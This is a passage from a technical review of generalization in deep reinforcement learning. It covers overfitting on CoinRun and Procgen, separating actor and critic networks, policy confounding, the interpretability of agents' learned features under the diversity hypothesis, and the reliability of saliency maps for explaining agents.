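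The third part discourages the policy network from encoding time. A small additional network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and outputs *D*, the probability that the first observation came earlier. (This *D* has nothing to do with the one in the bound.) The discriminator learns to get the order right, while the policy network learns to reduce

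*L* = −½ log *D* − ½ log(1 − *D*)

This loss is smallest when *D* is ½, meaning the discriminator can only guess. Features that contain no information about the order of observations also contain none about how many steps remain.

This last part could also remove useful information. In CoinRun the coin comes into view only near the end, so a feature that detects the coin also indicates that the observation comes late in the episode. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that this kind of invariance will not suit every problem.

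They tested the parts by removing or changing them:

| Version | Networks | What the policy network predicts besides actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | Separate | Advantage, with the penalty for encoding time | 163.7 on unseen levels |
| DAAC | Separate | Advantage | 162.3 on unseen levels |
| DVAC | Separate | Value | Worse than DAAC |
| AAC | Shared | Advantage and value | Worse than DAAC |

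The two scores are averages over all 16 Procgen games, scaled so that PPO scores 100. Raileanu and Fergus ran the DVAC and AAC comparisons on only four games. The penalty for encoding time added 1.4 points, well within the standard deviation of about 6 between runs, so nearly all of the gain came from the other two parts.

The DVAC result is the most informative. DVAC has a separate critic, as DAAC does, so the two would have done equally well if a better critic were the whole explanation. DVAC, whose policy network had to predict value, did worse, which fits the claim that value prediction brings in features that do not generalize. AAC also did worse than DAAC, even though it predicted the advantage, which suggests that adding a better prediction task does not undo the effect of the value error.

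Later results support separate networks more than advantage prediction. Garcin and colleagues found that separating the networks improved PPO's training and test scores without an additional task, which conflicts with the 2020 experiment. Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. They also found that value information can help a policy. Algorithms that trained the actor's features to predict value did well when they used large, varied batches of experience. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to information that holds on every level. For example, a coin two steps ahead means a high value whatever the background.

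### Is an overfitted critic harmful?

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an overfitted critic is no problem in PPO and may even help. PPO uses the critic only during training, to judge actions in states the agent has just visited, so the critic never has to evaluate a new level. If it has memorized the training levels, its estimates there will be very accurate, and the actor will get better feedback. They suggest this is one reason IDAAC works, since its separate critic can fit the values closely.

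This agrees with Raileanu and Fergus as long as the policy and critic use separate networks. DAAC's critic still produced the straight line on the Ninja level, but the agent scored 7.3 on unseen levels, compared with 5.9 for the PPO agent trained on the same number of levels. The critic had apparently memorized the level without causing the policy to memorize it too.

The two views conflict when the actor and the critic share a trunk. Bertoin and Rachelson wrote that a critic can overfit "without inducing overfitting in the policy," and the agents in their main experiments did share a trunk. But these agents also had a layer, between the trunk and the actor's output, that randomly swapped neighboring positions in the feature maps. That layer may have kept the policy from using the critic's features, so the experiments do not show that an ordinary shared trunk is safe. In an appendix, Bertoin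 and Rachelson note that shared feature maps contain features relevant to value as well as to the policy, and suggest that this is why their layer helped PPO more than it helped IDAAC.

On a few games, using the swapping layer on both the actor and the critic did worse than using it on the actor alone. That fits the paper's argument, but swapping positions may simply have made the critic less accurate about where things were.

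Researchers also disagree about whether an overfitted critic is accurate even on the training levels. PPO estimates the advantages for each new batch of play before the critic has trained on that batch, so a critic that has memorized exact pictures from earlier batches may be wrong about slightly different pictures from the same level. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this by measuring whether an update that improved the critic's estimate for one state also improved its estimates for others. Updates carried over less well as the number of training levels increased up to 200, which suggests that the critic was memorizing individual states.

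Moon and colleagues then regularized the critic, either by lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 or by penalizing large value estimates. Both changes raised average scores on training and unseen levels, which suggests that overfitting does harm. However, their base algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient, also trains the policy's features to predict value, so the gain may have come partly through those features. Their own method, which trains the critic less often and on more data, also improved generalization when the policy and critic shared a trunk, so separating the networks is not the only way to improve it.

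A critic can benefit from knowing the level. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic, but not the actor, a number identifying the training level. Two versions of this change raised the average normalized return on unseen Procgen levels by 21.2% and 40.8%.

A simple example from their paper shows why. An agent chooses among three actions, which give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 on an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on a hard one. If it picks at random and both levels are equally common, the average reward is 0.8 on the easy level, 0.2 on the hard one and 0.5 overall. A critic that cannot distinguish the levels compares every reward with 0.5. The worst action on the easy level then looks good, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the best action on the hard level looks bad, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. A critic that can distinguish them compares the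 rewards with 0.8 and 0.2 and judges both actions correctly. The agent would eventually find the best action with either critic, but with the first one, many individual updates go in the wrong direction.

Identifying the level can make the critic more useful, while memorizing individual images can make it less useful. Bertoin and Rachelson's argument holds when the critic overfits by identifying the level, provided that the policy does not pick up the features involved. Liu and colleagues' remedy gives the critic the level's number, which could improve its estimates and also remove its need to infer the level from the background. The improvement in return does not show how much each effect contributed.

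Even a separate critic affects the actor indirectly, because its estimates determine which actions the agent learns to take and therefore what it sees. Garcin and colleagues found that the features of PPO's actor contained 37% more information about value when the actor and critic were separate networks than when they shared one. This was because the agent visited states whose images contained more of this information, not because the actor got better at extracting it.

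On CoinRun, the difference between PPO and IDAAC is fairly small under the usual easy-mode test. Bertoin and Rachelson list returns on unseen levels of 9.0 for PPO and 9.4 for IDAAC.

### Correlations the agent creates itself

An agent can also create a spurious correlation by always behaving the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of its examples, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, which it can remember, and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

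Early in training the agent wanders, and only the signal indicates which goal is right. Later it settles on one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. Its location then also reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still score perfectly. This link between location and signal comes from the agent's own policy, not from the maze.

The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(*s*) be the part of the state *s* that the agent's representation keeps, such as its location. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action *a*,

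*R*_π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*_π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*)

or if the same kind of difference holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means placing the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive, which brings in every state that has the same location. An agent that follows its usual path to the green goal always earns 1. An agent placed at the green goal might have seen either signal, so the reward could be 1 or −1.

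Suau and colleagues tested PPO agents in a version of the maze where ice in the middle pushed them from one path to the other. Performance in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents settled into their paths, so the agents could handle such detours earlier in training and then lost the ability.

PPO is vulnerable because it learns only from its latest play. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept performing well when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another maze, Key2Door.

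In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) used a version of this task to study how the training signal affects policy confounding. Suppose the agent's representation includes its location but not whether it has the key. The table describes the moment when the agent is next to the door and moves toward it.

| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Chance of having the key at this spot | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
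|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, it almost always has the key when it reaches the door. Training on raw returns would reinforce the move by the same amount, 1, each time. The advantage shrinks as the situation becomes routine and grows in magnitude for the rare case without the key, so the few informative mistakes have more influence. In three small mazes, agents trained on advantages still succeeded after changes that caused agents trained on raw returns to fail.

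PPO already trains on advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small routine ones large again. Agents with this rescaling did badly in the altered Key2Door maze, while agents without it did well. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

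Policy confounding may contribute to failures in CoinRun, but how much is uncertain. Agents trained on few levels repeat each one thousands of times, and PPO discards old experience. Both conditions favor policy confounding. CoinRun agents also choose their actions partly at random, which can prevent the problem but does not always do so.

### When place or time is enough

When a level and the agent's behavior both repeat, the agent can base its actions on anything that tracks its progress. Suau and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which agents used a timer, their own posture or their recent actions in this way, though none of these shows the obstacle itself.

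A timer works less well when the agent acts partly at random, because the agent reaches the same saw at slightly different times in different episodes. The background does not have this weakness because it indicates where the agent is, regardless of when it gets there. This may make the background a more useful shortcut than time in a game like CoinRun.

The sparse reward adds to the problem. On a training level that the agent always completes, the return depends only on how many steps remain. The critic can therefore predict the return exactly from the agent's position, without any feature for saws or enemies. The policy still has to avoid them, but an agent that always clears a saw no longer loses reward by hitting it.

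But agents can learn such shortcuts even when reward is not sparse. Song and colleagues' Sonic agents earned reward throughout the level and still relied on the scoreboard to some extent. Repetition matters more than sparse reward, because an agent that gets a new level every episode cannot learn in advance what lies at a particular place, however often the game gives a reward.

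## What CoinRun agents look at after few or many training levels

In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues compared the networks of CoinRun agents trained on few levels with those of agents trained on many. This comparison is the main evidence that agents trained on few levels use the background.

They used the original CoinRun, with the painted velocity squares, and trained their main agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, roughly eight times as long as in the 2019 experiments. Its network is a cut-down IMPALA-CNN with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The last layer outputs nine numbers for the actions and one for the value, so the actor and the critic share all the earlier layers. The smaller network was easier to study because the units that recognized objects were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, whereas with 12 convolutional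 layers they were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable units.

### Dividing the value among hidden units

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or hidden units. Many saliency maps divide it among the pixels of the image, but Hilton and colleagues divided the value estimate among the units of the third convolutional layer. Each of that layer's 32 channels tests for its own pattern at every position on a grid of about 32 by 32, so each observation produces about 33,000 activations.

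Let *A*(*x*) be the activations that observation *x* produces in this layer, and let *F* be the rest of the network, which turns them into a value. The value estimate is then

*V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*))

A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by the slope of *F* with respect to it. This can be misleading because the slope only measures how much the value would change if the activation changed slightly. Suppose a coin detector has activation *a*, and the value is 0.90 + 0.05 × min(*a*, 1). When *a* is 2, a small change in *a* has no effect, so the slope is zero and so is the detector's attribution. But removing the detector would lower the value from 0.95 to 0.90.

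Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, avoids this problem by averaging the slope while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels:

attribution = *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(*α* *A*(*x*)) d*α*

∇*F* is the list of slopes, one per activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the example, the slope is 0.05 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so the average is 0.025. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 0.05, the amount the detector added to the value. The researchers approximated the integral by averaging the slopes at ten points on the path.

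The attributions for one observation add up to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), where *F*(0) is the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. A positive attribution means that a channel's activity at some position raised the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and a negative one means that it lowered that chance.

### Grouping the channels and naming the groups

Nobody can read 33,000 numbers per frame, so the next step reduces the 32 channels to a handful of groups. Hilton and colleagues took a few thousand observations from the agent's play and computed the attributions for each. They arranged the results in a table *M* with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to the original:

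*M* ≈ *W* *H*

Each row of *H* describes a group as a set of weights on the 32 channels, and *W* records how strongly each group is present at each position. Because no entry is negative, groups can't cancel each other, which tends to produce groups that correspond to separate parts of a scene. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts and entered these as separate rows.

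Each group gives one feature that the network computes across the picture. Most groups put nearly all their weight on a single channel, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered most. The researchers also tried factorizing activations, but attributions worked better when they wanted only a few groups, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the value.

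A common way to find out what a unit detects is to start from an image of random noise and adjust it until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For the CoinRun network, this produced shapeless clouds of color in every layer but the first. Hilton and colleagues therefore searched the agent's play for the positions where each feature responded most strongly, cut out those patches of the screen, and named each feature after looking at its patches.

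Naming a feature from its strongest image patches works only as well as those patches represent the feature. The researchers named one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" because its strongest patches happened to contain both saws and platforms, but it often responds to platforms without saws. A feature can also detect different things in different parts of the screen. For example, the coin feature responds to the velocity square in the upper left corner when the character is running right at full speed. To show such differences, the researchers made another version of the visualization with the strongest example for each screen position.

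### The agent trained on unlimited levels

The main agent trained on new levels throughout and failed fewer than one level in 100. When Hilton and colleagues reduced its third layer to four features, the patches showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of enemies moving right and the agent's character. A division into 16 features, based on activations, added terrain such as the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes, steps and walls.

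The features mostly affected the value as the rules of the game would suggest, with coins raising it and saws and enemies lowering it. Sometimes a feature had the opposite effect, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty with its own maps of CoinRun agents.

The agent's rare failures also fit the idea that it responds to the objects on the screen. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The agent steered too far right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the character was about to land on dropped below the edge of the picture, and the agent stopped steering toward it. This network has no memory, so an object that is out of sight cannot influence its next action. An agent that had memorized the level would have had less trouble, since it could have inferred the saw's position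 from the scenery. However, Hilton and colleagues picked these cases by hand, and they attribute the failures partly to unlucky draws from the policy's action probabilities.

Besides using attribution maps, "Understanding RL Vision" tested what happened when the feature for a hazard was removed from the network. The agent ran into that hazard much more often.

### Small patterns of pixels

Recognizing a saw takes much less information in CoinRun than in a photograph. The game draws its objects from a small set of images, so a few pixels in the right arrangement may be enough to identify an object. Hilton and colleagues came to believe that their agent identifies objects this way, for three reasons.

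The attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one example, ten of about 33,000 position-channel combinations accounted for more than 80% of the total. The early layers also seemed to consist largely of memorized color arrangements. Attempts to generate images from noise failed in the way one would expect if the network's detectors were reliable only on images from the game.

The researchers tried to make the network develop better vision. They retrained it on a version of the game with generated artwork for the objects, added noise to the pictures, and briefly tried training on images altered to fool the network. The images generated from noise did not improve. The researchers suggest that even the modified game can be solved with simple visual shortcuts. This is a guess, because they did not directly test whether the agent could play from a few pixels.

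Two errors fit this explanation. Hilton and colleagues found them by looking for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. In the first, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network misidentified a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the network misidentified the character, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

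Even an agent that generalizes almost perfectly can mistake part of the scenery for a coin. This is a different fault from relying on the background, because the network is responding to something that resembles a coin. A detector for a few yellow pixels beside a wall works on nearly every level the generator makes, so it passes the ordinary test on unseen levels. It is a shortcut only in the strict sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it could fail if someone redrew the coin. Training on more levels with the same artwork would be unlikely to replace it.

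### The agent trained on 100 levels

Hilton and colleagues then trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels and applied the same method. They found two differences.

The value estimate now rose smoothly during a level, much like the straight line Raileanu and Fergus found in Ninja. This suggests that the CoinRun network had also memorized how many steps remained.

The features had changed too. The ones the network used for its estimate focused on background objects, which Hilton and colleagues called irrelevant. These features are spurious in the sense defined earlier, because they help to predict reward on the training levels.

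The agent needs some cue for its place in the level to produce the smooth curve, and the attribution shows that the background is at least part of that cue. The layout could be another part. The researchers did not repeat their removal test on this agent, so no one knows how much worse its estimates would be without the background features.

The maps also show only what affects the value estimate, and a critic may rely on background features that the policy hardly uses. The policy plausibly uses them too, since it receives the same features as the critic in this network and the agent fails more than a third of new levels, but the maps can't confirm this.

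### From 100 to 100,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues next varied the number of training levels, training two agents for each of seven set sizes. They tested each agent on 10,000 training levels and 10,000 unseen ones, drawn with replacement, and extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers rated the features independently, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature counted as interpretable if it focused consistently on the same kind of object and its effect on the value made sense.

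The table gives the completion rates for both agents, and the mean and range of the four ratings (two researchers, two agents).

| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, unseen levels | Features rated interpretable, mean | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96%, 99.97% | 61.8%, 64.1% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.82%, 99.86% | 67.0%, 67.6% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.67%, 99.70% | 74.9%, 73.5% | 14% | 10–21% |
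| 3,000 | 99.65%, 99.46% | 89.9%, 90.4% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.47%, 99.39% | 97.5%, 97.4% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.55%, 99.50% | 98.7%, 98.9% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.57%, 99.37% | 99.3%, 99.4% | 84% | 70–96% |

The completion rates agree well with the 2019 experiment, despite the different network. This part of the result is solid.

The ratings are much less precise. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Across all 14 agents, their ratings differed by 17 percentage points on average. The apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels comes entirely from the 52.5% rating. Without it, the average for 100 levels would be 9%, and the share of features judged interpretable would rise slowly from the start.

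Even so, noise of this size cannot explain the overall trend. No rating for an agent trained on 3,000 levels or fewer was above 53%, and none for an agent trained on 30,000 or more was below 70%. Each researcher's average rating also rose between 100 and 100,000 levels, one from 34% to 94% and the other from 6% to 74%.

Bias is a greater concern than noise. The researchers were not completely blind, because they could see the value curve while rating, and a smooth curve is a sign of few training levels. A rater who expected the trend could have unintentionally scored agents with smooth curves lower. Rating was also tedious, so the team stopped once the trend seemed clear. This favors the expected result, since a chance fluctuation toward it ends the study, while one against it leads to more ratings. Hilton and colleagues list both flaws and call the results "primarily illustrative."

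The definition of interpretable causes a further problem. The raters marked a feature down if the attribution made no sense, and their example was a background object that affected the value. A feature that responded consistently to one particular cloud would therefore have failed, even though anyone could see what it detected. A low score can mean that a feature was unreadable, or that it was readable and spurious. The falling share of interpretable features is compatible with a growing reliance on backgrounds but does not measure it, because the raters did not record the two kinds of failure separately.

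If raters reject features that respond to the background, and those features make agents fail on new levels, then the scoring method itself makes interpretability and generalization rise together to some extent. But they don't always do so. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of new levels rose by 11 points while the interpretability ratings stayed low. Between 10,000 and 100,000, completion rose by less than two points and the ratings by 16.

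### The diversity hypothesis

To explain these results, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, a general rule that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level.

The argument for the "only if" half is that features people can understand are usually general ones, such as "saw ahead," and a network trained on data that vary little scores just as well by memorizing details as by learning general features.

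The "if" half is weaker because diversity alone cannot be enough. Training doesn't push a network to learn about things that don't matter to its task, however much they vary. Hilton and colleagues claim only that the "if" half holds very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

The phrase "at a given level of abstraction" comes from comparing layers. The readable features were in the third layer, which locates objects, and CoinRun's generator rearranges objects from level to level. The earlier layers handle colors and edges, which appear in only a few combinations in the game, and their features looked like memorized patterns. The later layers handle the consequences of what is on the screen. The game's rules are few and never change, and the researchers could not decipher the mixtures of objects they found in these layers.

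This match depends partly on the network's design. The researchers chose five convolutional layers because this gathered the object features in one place. With 12 layers, the same training levels gave less clear results.

Hilton and colleagues describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven," and some of their results fit it badly. Object positions were diverse, so if diversity mattered separately at each level of abstraction, generating images from noise should have worked for the object features, but it failed there too. They suggest this is because the method has to work backward through the early layers, which had seen little variety. If so, their generated artwork should have helped, but it did not. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged by what the task demands, so that varied artwork makes no difference if an agent can still succeed using a few pixels.

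That revision makes the hypothesis harder to test. If readable features don't appear, a defender can always say that the data were not diverse in the way that mattered. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose a measure of diversity before looking at the features.

### What later work adds

Hilton and colleagues published the weights of all their agents, including those trained on different numbers of levels. Since then, researchers have reused the network and the method more often than they have repeated the comparison between those agents.

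A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, which its author summarizes in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, comes closest to testing the "if" half. The thesis uses the same five-layer design in Heist, a Procgen maze game where the agent collects up to three colored keys, always in the same order, and then a gem. The agent trained on unlimited levels; this small network did not learn the game on the usual 200 to 500. If diverse levels led to one readable feature per object, the network should have developed separate channels for the blue key, the green key and so on.

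In one experiment, the agent followed the same path through a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time. In the last two convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and only the strength of the response differed. The activity along the path was almost identical in shape, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between objects. Adding the same constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer changed the agent's target. The agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time, but with the added constant it went for the green one 94% of the time.

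The sharing appears to be how this network represents its targets, rather than a result of channels mixing several features together. The thesis tested this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity using a larger number of units and often separate such mixtures. The new units showed the same pattern.

This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which varied levels produce a separate detector for each object, but it is only a partial test. Hilton and colleagues had found the last two layers hard to interpret in CoinRun too, and their object features came from the layer before those. In Heist, some channels of the first layer detected a single object with over 90% accuracy. The order of the keys never changes, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that the levels lacked diversity in the respect that the shared channels encode. The thesis covers one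 game and mostly one saved copy of one agent.

Recent work on CoinRun itself does not address the number of levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) applied two other attribution methods to five kinds of agent and measured how widely each agent's focus spread over the screen and how quickly it shifted. The agents trained on only ten levels, which is well within the range a network can memorize, according to the 2020 results. Without a comparison group trained on many levels, the differences between agents are weak evidence of what causes reliance on the background.

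Garcin and colleagues found that when the critic is separate from the actor, its features contain more information about the current level than the actor's do. This supports one part of the account more firmly because it did not depend on human raters. They also proved that even the best possible features for a policy can contain information about the level, so features that identify a level are not always a sign of memorization. In their assembly-line example, some levels have more defective parts than others, so how often "reject" is the right answer is a clue to which level it is.

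The attribution method multiplies activations by slopes entry by entry, which treats each channel as a meaningful unit. This worked in CoinRun, where the groups were nearly single channels. But a network can also spread a feature over many channels, and then the result depends on the coordinates chosen for the layer. In notes from 2024, Hilton described a version that does not depend on this choice, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses it for agents that play Atari games.

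Research on much simpler networks suggests why features might change with the amount of training data. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes small models trained on limited datasets, which stored individual examples when they had little data and the features those examples shared when they had more. In a follow-up note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan found the first behavior with up to about 1,000 examples and the second with more than about 10,000. They could not determine what the models were doing in between.

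The CoinRun ratings also rise mostly between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, but the matching numbers are probably a coincidence, since a level contains hundreds of different observations and the toy models had a single layer. A more interesting similarity is that a network that stores examples has features that look like nonsense to a person searching for objects, as most features of the 100-level agents did to the raters. The two studies are not fully independent, because Olah worked on both.

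Hilton and colleagues asked whether a large enough network might develop readable features even without diverse data, through double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its dataset grows. The toy models did show double descent as they moved from storing examples to storing features. But which of the two they ended up storing depended on the size of the dataset, so we can't infer whether a larger network trained on the same 100 CoinRun levels would stop using the clouds.

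## What a saliency map can and cannot show

The evidence that CoinRun agents trained on few levels rely on the scenery comes partly from attribution maps. The maps of the 100-level agent highlighted background objects, and the agent failed more than a third of new levels. A highlighted background does not prove that the policy depends on it, because some methods highlight parts of the picture that the network hardly uses. Even a policy that does depend on the background does not necessarily fail when the background changes.

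### How the maps are made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a perturbation method for agents that play from images. It blurs one small patch of the picture and measures how much the network's output changes. To blur the area around a pixel, the program mixes the original frame *I* with a blurred copy *B*:

*I*′ = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *I* + *M* ⊙ *B*

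The mask *M* is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. The policy network gives each action a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. If *z* is the list of scores for the original frame and *z*′ the list for the blurred one, the saliency of the pixel is half the sum of the squared differences:

*S* = ½ ‖*z* − *z*′‖²

The researchers calculated this for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 by 80 frame. They made a second map for the critic from the squared change in the value estimate. The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. This matters for the 100-level CoinRun agent because its maps covered only the value estimate.

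Blurring removes detail but leaves areas of uniform color unchanged, so a saliency map based on blurring would give a patch of plain blue sky almost no saliency even if the network used the color to recognize the level. The map can therefore miss a dependence on the background, and it can also exaggerate one.

Gradient maps show the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, or how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. They are quick to compute, but the game may be unable to display such a change, and Greydanus and colleagues found the maps hard to interpret. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each channel by its average slope, adds the channels together and keeps only the positive values to produce a coarse heat map.

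Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *q*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *q*ₖⱼ ) *R*ⱼ

Here *q*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

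### Highlights that come from the method

These methods can give different results for the same agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) built three versions of Pong and trained 50 agents on each. They labeled the balls, paddles and displayed scores as objects and counted every other pixel as background. On average, gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps put more than 60% of their relevance on the background. Relevance propagation put more on the objects. The agents were the same, so the difference came from the methods.

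A 60% share for the background is also less than it sounds, because the objects in Pong are small. If they cover 5% of the screen and get 40% of the relevance, an object pixel has on average about 13 times as much relevance as a background pixel. Some of the background's share may belong to the objects, since a blur centered just beside the ball changes the ball too.

An object's size can also affect relevance propagation. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, the method assigned it substantially more relevance even in untrained networks, which had not learned to rely on anything. In CoinRun, the background fills much of the screen, so it could receive a large share of the saliency for the same reason.

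Beylier and colleagues chose relevance propagation as their main method partly because its maps concentrate on objects. That suits a study of how agents divide their attention among objects, but it is a risky reason to trust the method here. Such a method could hide an agent's dependence on the scenery, and there is no known correct map to check it against.

One way to check a saliency method is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied this test to DQN agents in four games, starting with the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little at this first step. They changed much more when Huber and colleagues altered the formula to count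 only the score of the chosen action.

The original formula has a related weakness in policy networks. Suppose an agent gives jumping a score of 2 and walking a score of 1, which makes the probability of jumping 73%. A blur that raises both scores by 1 leaves this probability unchanged, while a blur that swaps the scores lowers it to 27%. The formula gives both blurs a saliency of 1, although only the second changes what the agent is likely to do.

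Song and colleagues used this method for their Sonic maps. They tested the highlighted scoreboard separately but not the clouds, so the map is the only evidence about the clouds.

A saliency map's score also depends on how the test hides pixels. Huber and colleagues hid a whole frame and then uncovered about 1% of it at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. With a good map, the network's output should recover quickly. For the Pac-Man agent's value estimates, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when black also hid the frame, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When random noise hid the frame instead, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps.

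A map therefore measures sensitivity to one kind of change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the advice to first work out which perturbation suits the task. Replacing the scenery is a better test of how a CoinRun agent will cope with new scenery than blurring it, because blurring a cloud can affect the network differently from swapping it for another cloud.

### What happened when researchers changed the scene

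In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) identified 11 papers that together made 46 claims based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents. All 46 treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behavior. Only three had further evidence. One of these concerned Ms. Pac-Man, where maps suggested that the agent had memorized positions. The experimenters placed an extra pellet next to the agent's usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

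Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. Saliency methods usually alter pixels directly, which can produce pictures that the game would never draw. The researchers instead used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that lets experimenters edit the internal state. They moved an object and let the game draw the new frame. If a highlight reflects a concept such as "a gap in the wall," it should move with the gap.

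In Breakout, the agent uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball above it, where it breaks many bricks in a row. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The highlight on the tunnel became weaker when Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern left and stronger when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original highlighting, so the highlight depended on where the tunnel was.

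In another test, using the maze game Amidar, the researchers checked whether enemies closer to the player were highlighted more strongly, as they seemed to be. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak, and its direction differed among the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

These two tests are strong evidence against reading the maps as showing what the agent has understood. They are weaker evidence about its behavior, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the highlights changed, not what the agent did. An agent might still aim at the shifted tunnel, or avoid nearby enemies even if the strength of their highlights was unrelated to distance.

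A third test did measure performance. The score display in Amidar was often as salient as the player's character, so the researchers altered the displayed number in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward under each change, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. It must have relied on the score in some way, as the map suggested. But the saliency of the score varied over time in almost the same way under every change. For all three saliency methods they tried, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was below 0.3. The map identified a feature that mattered, but it didn't show how the agent used that feature or how much a given change would reduce its reward.

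### Dependence without failure

Even if a test shows that the policy depends on the background, the agent may still do well on new levels. In the earlier worked example, the agent trained on 100 levels gave 92% of the correct output on a new background. In a game with a few distinct actions, an 8% error may not change which action the agent prefers.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar pattern in reward models, which are networks that learn to predict reward and can then be used to train an agent. For the Atari game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the predictions became much noisier, so the model did depend on it. Yet an agent trained on those noisy predictions did roughly as well in the game. In Breakout the map highlighted the ball, and removing the score had no effect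 on the predictions. (Breakout updates its displayed score one step after the reward, too late to help the model.)

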